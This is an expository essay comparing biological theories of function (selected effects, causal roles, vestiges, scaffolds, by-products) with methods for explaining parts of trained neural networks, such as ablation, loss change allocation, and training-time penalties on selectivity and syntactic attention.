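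### A kangaroo in a bushfire

Millikan also argues that biologists cannot pick out the right causal roles without relying on history. Griffiths illustrates this with kangaroos, which digest grass and sometimes burn in bushfires. The animal's parts contribute to both of these complicated processes, and a researcher could work out what the fur, fat and muscles each do as a kangaroo burns. Yet physiologists study the kangaroo's digestive system and not its "combustion system". On Millikan's view, the difference is that natural selection favored the gut for digesting food but favored no part for its role in burning.

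Millikan uses the example of a washing machine. It washes clothes, but it also rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room, and nothing about the machine itself determines which of these effects to explain or the conditions under which it is supposed to run. It needs a level floor, ordinary air pressure and the right voltage, but it could also wash clothes if someone turned the agitator by hand, which was a normal way to run a washer in the 1920s. People can ask the manufacturer how a machine is supposed to work, but Millikan says living things come with no such instructions. Someone has to decide which inputs are allowable, which changes are normal and which are damage, and whether a kangaroo's fleas count as part of the system.

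If she is right, physiology depends on evolutionary history even when physiologists never mention it. Writers who hold this view often quote the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who wrote in 1973 that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Griffiths shows that Dobzhansky was claiming biology makes sense only if living things share a history. He was arguing against the idea that God had created each species separately, and his evidence was the pattern of similarities among species and their distribution over the earth. Hawaii, for example, has a greater diversity of *Drosophila* flies than anywhere else. That is puzzling if each species was created separately, but it makes sense if a few flies reached young, isolated islands and their descendants spread into unoccupied ways of life. Later writers read him as saying that biology makes sense only if the parts of living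 things are adaptations to particular selection pressures. His evidence for shared ancestry does not establish this, since he knew that special creation also predicts well-adapted organisms.

### How experimenters assign functions

According to Griffiths, the philosophers Marcel Weber and Arno Wouters both start from the fact that experimental biologists assign functions without studying how the parts evolved, as the discoverers of the bacterial RNA switch did. Both philosophers therefore needed another way to exclude the burning kangaroo. Wouters chose the capacity to stay alive. He separates a part's *biological role*, its contribution to some activity of the organism, from its *biological advantage*, its effect on the organism's chances compared with something else that might take its place. That alternative need never have existed. For example, a physiologist can explain why a large animal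 has a circulation by showing that oxygen could not reach its inner cells by diffusion alone, whether or not large animals without a circulation ever existed and lost out to those with one. Weber arranges roles in a hierarchy, in which an ion channel contributes to a nerve impulse, the impulse to a movement, and the movement to some ultimate capacity of the whole organism. He suggests that this may be the capacity to maintain its own form over time. He deliberately leaves out having offspring so that the account also covers sterile animals.

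Neither account needs selection history, but Griffiths shows that both exclude too much if they are about individual survival alone. The mouthparts of adult mayflies fail to develop fully, which does nothing to keep a mayfly alive. In some small Australian marsupials of the genus *Antechinus*, a frenzied mating season ends with the collapse of the males' immune systems, and all the males die. The mechanisms behind this are clearly part of how the animal functions, because they belong to a strategy for leaving offspring. (Griffiths adds that Wouters always meant to include reproduction.)

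Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, raises another objection from the opposite side. She argues that physiologists rely on a notion of normal, proper function when they explain how bodies and brains operate, and that this notion is scientifically useful even if such functions are selected effects. She concedes that a selected function has no causal power of its own in the living body. The way physiologists write gives her position some support, since they describe the healthy heart of a species and treat a leaking valve as a fault. It is still disputed whether the standard for "healthy" has to come from the history of selection.

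### A regress, and a way out of it

Griffiths argues that the standard cannot come from the past, because biologists could never begin to apply it. Some sperm in a single ejaculate are oddly shaped, and biologists have disagreed over whether they are defective or specialised, perhaps for interfering with the sperm of rival males. To show that interference is their selected function, a biologist needs a causal analysis showing that such sperm helped ancestral males leave more offspring by interfering with rivals. If the biologist can do that analysis without knowing what the sperm were for in still earlier ancestors, then the biologist can also analyse living males without knowing what the sperm were for in their ancestors. If not, the biologist has to analyse the earlier ancestors first, and the same problem arises for every generation before them.

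Selected functions may still be real and knowable, but biologists cannot start from them, because every claim about what selection favoured depends on a claim about what some part did at the time. A common reply is that biologists can start by guessing a selected function and use the guess to guide their experiments. Griffiths answers that someone who has no idea what an unfamiliar organ does has no reason to guess one selection pressure rather than another. In practice, that person guesses that the organ contributes to survival and reproduction in a way that organs do in better-known animals.

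As an alternative to Millikan's account, Griffiths proposes that biological functioning consists of the causal roles that contribute to an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce, as the best current theory of evolution describes that capacity. A kangaroo's digestion meets this standard but its combustion does not, regardless of its ancestry. Griffiths compares this forward-looking standard with astronomy. Someone who believes that God made the planets last night has to reject the usual account of how they reached their positions, but can still use the same physics to predict where they will be tomorrow.

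Evolutionary theory helped biologists explain why the kakapo, a large flightless parrot in New Zealand, produced too many males after conservationists gave the birds extra food. The theory predicts that well-fed mothers gain by investing in the sex whose number of offspring varies more, which is usually the male. The biologists therefore recognised that the skewed ratio was a response to the feeding programme rather than bad luck. They did not need a detailed history of the kakapo to apply the theory.

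One objection is that an animal's "natural" environment can only mean the one in which it evolved, so the account depends on history after all. Griffiths replies that biologists can study how the cane toad thrives in Australia, where it did not evolve. His account still requires choosing an environment, and he gives two reasons for usually choosing the historical one: organisms tend to work better there, and studying them there helps with later questions about their evolution. He also allows that facts about past selection can support a claim about a mechanism, but a description of what a part contributes does not have to refer to them. The second step of the case for history therefore holds for only one sense of "for".

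### Is 80 per cent of the human genome functional?

The two definitions can give very different answers to a seemingly factual question. In September 2012 ENCODE, a consortium of more than 400 scientists, reported assigning biochemical functions to 80 per cent of the human genome. Many newspapers announced the end of "junk DNA". Comparisons between species had suggested that natural selection maintains about a tenth of the genome or less.

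ENCODE's scientists counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encodes a defined product or shows a reproducible biochemical signature. They tested 147 cell types for signatures such as copying into RNA, binding by proteins, and chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around. One signature in one cell type was enough, and 80.4 per cent of the genome met this standard. Much of this came from the broadest tests. About 62 per cent of the genome was copied into RNA, while the sites where the consortium detected transcription factors covered about 8 per cent.

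Estimates based on selection compare the genomes of related species. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but harmful ones tend to disappear because their carriers leave fewer descendants. Related species therefore differ less in stretches that selection maintains than in neutral stretches, where changes do neither harm nor good. If a neutral stretch would have accumulated 100 differences and a stretch of the same length shows only 40, selection has removed about 60 per cent of them. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues compared mammals in this way, using insertions and deletions of DNA letters, and estimated that selection now constrains 8.2 per cent of the human genome. They estimated that only 2.2 per cent has been constrained in both humans and mice since their lineages separated, so the constrained portion changes over time.

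In 2013, Dan Graur and colleagues attacked ENCODE's claim that 80 per cent of the human genome is functional, using the same six-letter example as Griffiths, TATAAA. Selection may preserve one TATAAA because it starts the copying of a gene. Another may arise elsewhere by mutation and bind the same protein with no further effect. ENCODE's test counts both as functional. Such accidental matches must be common. A given six-letter sequence turns up by chance about once in 4,096 (4⁶) positions, so a random string as long as the human genome, 3.1 billion letters, would contain about 750,000 copies of TATAAA on each strand. Graur and colleagues added that if 80 per cent of the genome is functional but selection maintains no more than 10 per cent, then at least 70 per cent must somehow keep its functions while mutations accumulate in it.

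Ford Doolittle's criticism, also from 2013, was a thought experiment. A pufferfish has about an eighth as much DNA as a human, and some lungfish have about forty times as much as a human. Suppose researchers ran ENCODE's tests on both fish. If the number of "functional" elements rose with the size of the genome, a lungfish would have far more of them than a human, without any sign that it needs them. In that case, either the extra DNA has some function that depends only on its amount, or the tests detect something other than function.

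ENCODE's 80 per cent is a count of effects, so it meets neither the selected-effect standard, for which the figure is 8 per cent, nor Cummins's causal-role standard. A causal role is a contribution to a capacity of a containing system, and a protein that sits on a stretch of DNA with no further consequence contributes to nothing that anyone wants to explain. A causal-role figure would require experiments that remove DNA and look for a change. In 2004 Marcelo Nobrega and colleagues deleted two long stretches of DNA without genes from mice, about 2.3 million letters in all, and found no clear difference in the animals. Yet those stretches contained more than a thousand short sequences that humans and rodents share, which is the usual sign of selection. The sequences may do nothing in a mouse, but it seems just as likely that their effects are too slight or too rare for a laboratory to detect.

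In 2014 members of ENCODE accepted that biochemical, genetic and evolutionary methods measure different things and that none of them gives a complete list of functional DNA. For most purposes the evolutionary estimate of 8 per cent is the better guide to how much of the genome matters to the organism, although it misses functions that evolved too recently to be detected this way and functions that do not depend on the exact sequence.

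### What ablation measures

Researchers can use ablation to estimate a part's causal role in a neural network. They silence the part and measure how much the loss rises on text that requires a particular capacity. Choosing the text corresponds to choosing the capacity in Cummins's account. For example, silencing an induction head might raise the loss considerably on a story with recurring names but hardly at all on a list of unrelated words.

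Researchers studying neural networks can easily repeat ENCODE's mistake of inferring function from activity. Almost every part of a network becomes active on some input, just as most DNA shows some biochemical signature in some cell, and a neuron that responds only to pictures of dogs may still contribute nothing to recognising them. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a part has no role because silencing it does no harm. Cummins noted that a healthy person can lose the left kidney and still clear waste from the blood, even though that is the left kidney's function. Similarly, if two attention heads do the same job, ablating either one alone may change nothing, so a researcher has to silence both to see their effect.

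Ablation doesn't show why a part is there. Biologists usually have to reconstruct events that nobody recorded to find that out for an animal, but a researcher who trains a network can measure something very close to it during training.

### Giving each weight its share of the credit

Consider an idealised version of gradient descent, called *gradient flow*, in which the steps are infinitely small. With *t* for training time, each weight *w*ᵢ changes at the rate

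d*w*ᵢ/d*t* = −∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ,

where ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate

d*L*/d*t* = Σᵢ (∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ)(d*w*ᵢ/d*t*) = −Σᵢ (∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ)².

The sum has one term for each weight. If a network had just two weights, with slopes of 3 and 1, the loss would be falling at a rate of 10, with 9 due to the first weight's movement and 1 to the second's. Adding up one weight's terms over the whole run gives its total credit,

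*c*ᵢ = ∫ (∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ) d*w*ᵢ,

and the credits of all the weights add up to the final loss minus the initial loss. A negative credit means that the weight's movements lowered the loss. Since squares are never negative, no weight in gradient flow ever raises it.

A weight's effect on the loss resembles a selected effect because it explains how the weight came to have its value. In one way, the connection between what a part does and how it came to be as it is is closer in training than in evolution. Cummins objected that what a vacuole does cannot rewrite the genetic plan that specifies it, but a training procedure measures the effect of changing a weight and uses that measurement to update the weight.

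The credit depends on the weights' history, so nobody can work it out from the final weights. For example, a network that multiplies two weights, *a* and *b*, and should output 1 can have the loss *L* = (1 − *ab*)². We can move both weights by hand from 0 to 1 in different orders. If *a* moves first, the loss stays at 1 because *b* is still 0, and *b* then gets the whole credit of −1 when it moves. If *b* moves first, *a* gets all the credit. If they move together, each gets −½. The starting weights, final weights and total credit are the same in all three cases.

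### Half the weights pull the wrong way

Real training takes finite steps, each based on a small sample of the data. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, measured the credits in such runs with a method they named Loss Change Allocation. At every step they multiplied each weight's movement by the slope of the loss over the entire training set. Because the slope changes during a step, using a single slope per step overstated the fall in the loss more than fortyfold in one run. They instead averaged the slopes at the beginning, middle and end of each step, counting the middle one four times as much as each of the others, and divided steps further where necessary. This reduced the error in that run to about a quarter of one per cent.

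They applied the method to small networks that classify handwritten digits or small colour photographs. In gradient flow, every weight that moves would help lower the loss. In these runs, between 50 and 58 per cent of the weights that had any effect at an average step lowered the loss, and the rest raised it. A typical weight helped about half of the time, so there was no small group of reliable weights. In one photograph classifier, weights reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. Weights can move in a harmful direction because a sample of data is misleading, because a step is too large, or because *momentum*, a common technique that carries earlier movements forward, keeps a weight going after the slope has reversed. The networks learned because helpful movement slightly exceeded harmful movement.

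Whole layers, the stages of a network's computation, could also raise the loss. In ten runs of the photograph classifier, changes to the weights of the first and last layers raised the loss over training as a whole, while changes to all the layers between them lowered it. When Lan and colleagues froze the last layer at its random starting weights, the network reached a lower loss than before. They suspected that this layer had been reacting too late to changes in the others. When they reduced its momentum so that it responded to more recent information, its changes began to lower the loss, while the layers next to it lowered the loss less and eventually raised it.

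The frozen last layer has one kind of function without the other. Its weights never changed during training, so its credit is exactly zero. Yet it turns the results of the earlier layers into scores for "cat", "truck" and so on, and the network could not classify anything without it. Training shaped the other layers to suit it. The mismatch was even greater in the ordinary runs, where the last layer was just as indispensable even though the changes to its own weights had, on balance, made the network worse. A researcher who judged layers by credit alone would wrongly dismiss it.

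Lan and colleagues cite an earlier method, published in 2017 by Friedemann Zenke and colleagues, that scores the importance of weights in a similar way but from small samples of data. *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same integral to find which weights are responsible when a network gets worse at its first task while learning a second. The credit is relative to a chosen loss, as a causal role is relative to a chosen capacity. The same change to a weight can help with the new task and hurt the old one. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) applies Loss Change Allocation to translation networks.

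Crediting a weight's movement with lowering the total loss still does not show what the movement was good for. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, came closer by dividing the credit further. They computed it separately for each example, and they replaced single weights with *directions*, which are fixed combinations of changes to many weights. They chose directions along which the loss curves most sharply, then grouped examples whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction.

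Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this method on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of an answer require a carry from the column before, and ordinary loss curves did not separate these digits from the rest. Even in the purest group obtained from those curves, only 51 per cent of the digits involved a carry. Grouping digits by the credits for single weights raised this to 79 per cent, and using credits for directions raised it to 97 per cent. In a three-layer model trained on English Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The researchers chose the final labels for these groups partly by hand. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and heavy computation, so nobody knows yet how well it would work on a large model. But it produces the right kind of evidence for a claim about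 selected effects, namely that a particular change in the weights took hold because it lowered the loss on particular examples.

### No rivals

Training differs from natural selection in that it lacks the actual competitors Millikan requires. Hearts that pumped well spread because animals with worse hearts left fewer young. A training run has only one network, and no population of induction heads from which the best survived. The slope ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ compares that network with one that never existed, since it gives the change in the loss if the weight *w*ᵢ were slightly larger and everything else stayed the same.

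In Wouters's terms, that is a biological advantage. It also answers Tinbergen's question about survival value, which, in a passage Griffiths quotes, includes whether a process promotes survival better than "slightly different processes" would. A weight's credit is therefore a running total of advantages, each measured when it altered the weight. This explains the weight historically, but not by selection among rivals. The difference may not matter much to someone who wants to know why a network has an induction head, since the head's usefulness still helped to bring it about. It does matter for arguments that depend on populations, such as the inference that a part must have outperformed the alternatives, because gradient descent never tried most of them.

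Proper functions also belong to parts copied from earlier parts, whereas a weight persists through training and changes its value. Credit covers only those changes, so it leaves out whatever a random starting weight already did well. The loss is a cleaner standard than survival only as long as it stays the same. Developers often train a language model on text first and then on other objectives, so a head that received credit under one objective may have its present form because of another. The engineers who wrote the objectives know what they were, so they avoid Millikan's problem with the kangaroo during training. Once people use the finished model for their own purposes, they have to choose again which capacity to explain.

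On something like Millikan's view, whether the heads have functions in the network whose weights someone typed in from a printed list depends on where the list came from. If it came from a trained network, the typed heads are copies of heads that training shaped, and they inherit functions from them, as a child's heart does from its parents' hearts. If a random-number generator happened to produce the same values, the heads have no such functions, although they find "Ortega" in exactly the same way.

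## Leftover parts, side effects and temporary supports

Before birth, the canal that Harvey described between the pulmonary artery and the aorta carries blood past the lungs, which hold no air yet. The fetus's heart can fail if the canal closes too soon. The canal normally closes shortly after birth, and within weeks it shrinks to a short band of tissue that carries no blood.

The canal is a *scaffold*, a part that a system needs to reach its final state but not afterwards. The band is a *vestige*, a part that has lost the role that explains its presence. A *by-product* is a side effect of something else and never had a role of its own. Blood is red, for example, because the molecule that carries its oxygen happens to be red.

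A vestige has lost a selected-effect function, but it can still have a causal role. The human tailbone no longer supports a tail, yet pelvic floor muscles attach to it. A scaffold that remains at the end is also a vestige.

In a network, researchers can tell these cases apart by intervening at different times. They can prevent the part from forming, ablate it soon after it forms, or ablate it after training. The definitions lead to the following predictions.

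| Kind of part | It never forms | Researchers ablate it early | Researchers ablate it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working part | Lasting harm, unless another part takes over | Harm | Harm |
| Scaffold | Lasting harm | Harm | No harm |
| Vestige that was never a scaffold | No lasting harm | Harm | No harm |
| By-product | No harm | No harm | No harm |

These predictions assume that the rest of the network has not come to depend on a useless part merely because it is there.

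### A nerve that takes the long way round

The left recurrent laryngeal nerve controls most of the muscles on the left side of the voice box. It branches off a larger nerve in the chest, hooks under the aorta beside the remains of Harvey's canal, and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe this detour adds several metres. A present-state explanation of the nerve can easily include the detour as extra distance that impulses travel before the muscles contract. At 50 metres per second, four extra metres delay each impulse by 0.08 seconds.

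Anatomists explain the detour by how the embryo develops. Early on, the embryo has hardly any neck, and arteries and nerves run through a row of arches on each side of its throat. The nerve that will serve the voice box takes a short route behind the artery of the last arch. Then the neck lengthens and the heart sinks into the chest. The artery, which on the left becomes Harvey's canal, pulls the loop of nerve down with it. In a fish, the heart stays close to the gills, and the corresponding nerve runs almost straight to its gill.

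The right-hand nerve to the voice box normally loops under the artery to the right arm. In at most about one person in a hundred, that artery develops along an unusual route, so no vessel holds the nerve down and it runs directly to the voice box. The nerve still works normally, although a surgeon who does not expect it there may cut it. The nerve is therefore a working part whose detour is a by-product. An anatomist who had never seen an embryo could learn from these people that the voice box does not need the detour, but not how the artery came to be in the way.

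### Spandrels

In 1979 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained that biologists overlook by-products. Their paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, opens with St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on arches. Gould and Lewontin argued that putting a dome on arches always creates spandrels, the tapering triangular surfaces between neighbouring arches. At St Mark's, mosaics fill the spandrels so well that a visitor might think the whole design was made for them. In their view, biologists too often divided an animal into traits, invented a use for each, and, when one explanation failed, invented another of the same kind. One of their examples was the human chin, which may be only a result of how two regions of the jaw grow.

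Mayr replied in 1983 that asking what a trait is for had been enormously productive in biology. He thought by-products were hard to prove, since a trait with no known use may have one that nobody has found yet, and he wanted biologists to exhaust the adaptive explanations first. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned the architectural example. He argued that something has to fill the corners under a dome, but builders had several ways to do it and may have chosen smooth surfaces because these suit mosaics.

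Both replies are reasonable, but Mayr's rule lets a biologist keep trying adaptive explanations and never have to accept that a trait is a by-product. Researchers who study neural networks can avoid this problem because they can stop a part from forming, train the network again and compare the two networks.

### The case against studying only the last checkpoint

Saphra's 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, applies these ideas to neural networks. By "creationism" she means explaining a trained model from its last checkpoint alone, as if it had appeared in that form. A pattern that researchers find in the finished model, such as a neuron that responds to one thing, may be a vestige like the tailbone or a side effect (her example is junk DNA), even if they have a plausible story about its purpose. She doubts that silencing a part of the model always shows whether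 that part has a purpose, because the altered model is in a state that never occurred in training and may behave erratically even if it did not rely on the part.

In an example from her own research, her team trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds, and the results fell into clusters that handled new inputs differently. The team suspected that a run could get trapped in one cluster, but the finished models were equally consistent with some runs being slower and needing more training to reach the better cluster. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some models did move to the better one.

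Saphra concedes that some claims about a trained model don't require knowing how it developed. She writes that even ancient people could tell that eyes see and hearts pump blood, and that researchers can likewise learn from a finished model that a neuron responds to some property or that the model contains some piece of information. She jokingly ends her list of obvious organs with brains as refrigerators, which weakens the concession by showing that an organ's function can be misread. The heart's function was not so obvious before Harvey either, though he worked it out without knowing how hearts evolved. Saphra also accepts that causal claims require experiments, not just observations of a model in training.

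In a second essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, she takes her standard of evidence from ornithology. Each female prinia, a small African bird, lays eggs with her own pattern of swirls and speckles. The patterns work as signatures that let her tell her eggs from those that a cuckoo finch lays in her nest, though scientists first assumed they were camouflage. Some of the best evidence for signatures comes from nesting birds that spread to islands without such parasites, where the patterns faded over generations. A trait that has lost its role can therefore decay, and its decay is evidence of what the role was.

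### Neurons that respond to one class of picture

An image classifier assigns each picture to a class, such as "cat" or "truck", and some of its neurons respond far more to one class than to the others. Researchers measure this with a selectivity index,

SI = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂),

where *μ*₁ is the neuron's average response to the class that excites it most and *μ*₂ is its average response to the rest. A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on everything else scores 0.5. A neuron that responds to all classes alike scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

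Earlier researchers ablated these selective neurons to test whether the network uses them to classify pictures, and got conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablation could not have settled the question. Ablating a neuron shows what happens when a network loses something it had throughout training, but not whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training by subtracting *α* times the network's average selectivity from the loss, so that a negative *α* penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

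They trained twenty networks at each setting. In an 18-layer network trained on small photographs, a penalty with *α* = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. A penalty three times as strong cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy the same as with no penalty, and still stronger penalties lowered it. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25 per cent at *α* = 5. In a 20-layer network trained on a different set of pictures, they could cut selectivity about twentyfold while losing about two percentage points of accuracy. They also checked that the networks had not spread the selectivity over combinations of neurons.

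*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines the course of training to find out why networks form selective neurons when they do so well without them. The study used a 50-layer network and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply within the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures), fell over the next few, and settled at a lower level. It stayed high in the last layers, as expected, because those layers have to name the class.

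Their ablations only modestly support the idea that these neurons were once important. Silencing the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, though this was less clear in one group of layers. But silencing random neurons did even more damage at every epoch.

The better evidence comes from penalising selectivity in these layers at different times, with *α* = −20.

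| Period of the penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, without a break | Lower, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Close to normal |
| The first four epochs only | Recovered by epoch 20 |

The two studies seem to contradict each other, because Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity from the start and accuracy rose. The results probably differ mainly because the penalties differed in strength. When Ranadive and colleagues used *α* = −1, they found little difference between penalised and ordinary networks, and in both studies very strong penalties from the start did harm. Networks seem to form more selective neurons than they need, but still need some early in training. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that a model improves if researchers prevent it from developing such neurons, which is true of a moderate penalty in one of these networks but not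 in general.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call selective neurons a "vestigial remnant of early training", and Ranadive and colleagues also use the word "vestige". The word suits the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network, because they mattered more earlier in training and the network does almost as well if a penalty suppresses them after the first epoch. But the argument is incomplete, because Ranadive and colleagues plotted averages over layers, which do not show whether the neurons that are selective at the end are the same ones that were selective in the first epoch. If they are different neurons, the late ones may be by-products. Biderman and colleagues also call selectivity a side effect of training, which is a different claim from calling it a vestige.

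Nobody has shown that the early burst of selectivity is a scaffold, and the last row of the table counts against the idea, because networks that went without the burst for four epochs caught up later. Perhaps the burst only speeds up training. Or a network may need a period of selectivity at some point, and these networks had theirs after the penalty ended. Researchers could check this by measuring selectivity during the recovery. It is also possible that a very strong extra term in the loss disrupts the first epoch whatever it penalises, since strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs did harm too. An equally strong penalty on some irrelevant property would be a useful control. On present evidence, "vestige" is the safer word for the selectivity that remains at the end of training.

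### Attention heads that follow grammar

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. In "The bird ___ ugly nests", the missing verb depends on its subject and its object. Some of BERT's attention heads link verbs to their subjects, and others link verbs to their objects. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call this *syntactic attention structure* in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). To measure it, they took the head that best traces each grammatical relation and counted how often its strongest link is to the correct word.

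Two studies from 2019 had suggested that this structure matters. Clark and colleagues observed it in a finished model, and Voita and colleagues found that removing grammatical heads from a finished model did more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues wanted stronger evidence and began by comparing 25 finished copies of BERT that differed in their seeds. Copies with more syntactic attention were no better at predicting hidden words. Nor did they do better on BLiMP, a grammar test with 67 sets of a thousand sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher score. (The printed *R*² values for these comparisons are −2,821 and −317. An ordinary squared correlation lies between 0 and 1, so the plotted points are better evidence here than the figures.)

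A connection did appear during training. In three new runs, syntactic attention rose abruptly about 20,000 steps in, just as the loss began to fall steeply. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the BLiMP score jumped soon afterwards. This order suggests that the attention structure made the grammatical ability possible, but does not prove it. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically connected words. They also trained the models further on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were as follows.

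| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The models with suppressed attention never had the abrupt improvement in grammar, and their BLiMP score of 0.67 is the main evidence that the structure matters. But guessing would score 0.5, so these models still scored 0.17 above chance, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models. Something else must therefore support most of their grammar.

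Promoting the structure made the improvement come earlier but did not raise the final BLiMP score, and it made the loss much worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention only has to reach a threshold. If all 25 finished models had passed that threshold, this would also explain the lack of correlation among them. Similarly, heart size might not predict health among healthy adults, although all of them need a heart.

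When Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress syntactic attention, the loss dropped early, at about step 6,000, suggesting a different strategy that seems to rely on more distant words. Brief suppression helped slightly, though the advantage faded in longer runs. When they continued the suppression well past step 6,000, the abrupt rise in syntactic attention never came, even after they lifted the penalty. They conclude that the two strategies compete.

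These results make it unlikely that syntactic attention is a by-product. Some doubt remains because grammatically connected words tend to be close together, so the penalty also limits the use of nearby words. The results do not show whether syntactic attention is a working part or a scaffold. Every suppressed run began with suppression, so the model that lacked the structure at the end had also lacked it throughout training. In their work on selectivity, Ranadive and colleagues avoided this problem by starting some penalties late. Researchers could do the same here by letting the structure form, suppressing it while training continues, and testing whether the model keeps its grammatical ability.

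### Damage from removing a useless part

A defender of present-state explanation might say that this retraining is unnecessary, because we can ablate the grammatical heads in the finished model instead. If the model's grammar gets worse, it uses the heads, and if it doesn't, they are unused. On this view, the training history explains only why the heads are there.

Saphra's answer, in *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*, and in the paper with Chen, is that removing a useless part can do damage too. Suppose that a head traced grammar early in training and that the model later acquired a better method. The head's output still flows into the sum that later layers read, where it is now noise, and training adjusts a later part to subtract it. If the useful signal is *s* and the old head adds *v*, the later part adds −*v*, and the total is

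*s* + *v* − *v* = *s*.

Ablating the old head leaves *s* − *v*, and the model makes mistakes. The experimenter concludes that the model relies on the head, but the head has become an entangled vestige, and the model would do equally well if both parts were removed.

This is a good objection to ablating one part at a time, but not to present-state explanation, because everything that makes the head useless is in the final weights. An experimenter who silences the head together with the part that cancels it will see no damage. Finding that pair is hard, because the standard BERT has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples, and other parts of the network could do the cancelling too. Checkpoints can narrow the search by showing which heads had a role early on, so the experimenter needs history only in the weak sense.

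Large language models contain parts that mislead a careless experimenter in a similar way. Typically, fewer than ten of a model's activations at a given stage are a few orders of magnitude larger than the rest. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that setting these "massive activations" to zero badly damages a model, while setting them to their average over many inputs makes almost no difference. The rest of the model therefore depends on a constant value being present, but zeroing that value cannot show whether it does a job or whether other parts have only adjusted to it.

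Changing the design gives better evidence. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations do not form in models that have separate adjustable constants to do the same job, so the activations probably have a function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reaches the same conclusion because two fairly small language models, given a protected channel for their answers, formed massive activations again inside it. This argument is weaker, since a by-product would also return whenever its cause did, just as spandrels appear whenever a dome is built on arches.

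The most direct test for an entangled vestige compares networks that never had the part with networks that had it and lost it. If the first group does well and the second does badly, the damage comes from the way the rest of the network adapted to the part. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) describes such a test on small simulated networks with an extra type of cell, modelled on large neurons in the human brain. All 13 networks learned their task when trained without the extra cells from the start. When the researchers instead removed the cells at the fifth epoch, 2 of 13 failed. One of these two reached only 53 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.5 per cent in the run without the cells. Entanglement would produce this pattern, but so could chance, since two failures distributed at random over the 26 runs would both fall in the second group about one time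 in four.

### Heads that change their role

Researchers can track when a part loses its role by ablating it at many checkpoints. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) follows three attention heads in one layer of a language model on a single task. One head contributed early and another was prominent at step 3,000, but by step 32,000 removing either improved the result. The third still helped at the last checkpoint, at step 143,000. The first two heads had become harmful vestiges for this task. They may still help on other text, and the experiment does not show whether the model could have learned the task without them.

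Induction heads, which predict "Ortega" after "Captain" if the pair appeared earlier in the text, may be temporary supports for learning a more complex mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied how 12 language models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The models depend mainly on *function vector heads*, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate, and many of these began as induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. If they are right, training converts a temporary support into a lasting part of the model, somewhat as two bones of the reptile jaw became bones of the mammalian ear. A researcher could test the idea by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function vector heads still appear.

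### A leftover rule for unfamiliar inputs

Ablation can also miss a part that still matters. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answer for every training string. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also requires the brackets to nest properly. All the models learned to classify such strings almost perfectly. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings like ")(" and "())(", which satisfy the first rule but not the second.

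Most models followed one rule or the other, but a small group judged strings by the first bracket alone, accepting "())(" and rejecting ")(". They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the incorrect ones wrong. Li and colleagues believe that the rule belongs to a vestigial circuit, which the models had learned to suppress on familiar strings only. Two observations support this. Other single-layer models went through a phase during training in which their answers matched the first-bracket rule, then stopped matching it. The rule also survived only in single-layer models trained without a penalty on large weights, the same kind of penalty that removed the memorised answers in the clock-arithmetic network.

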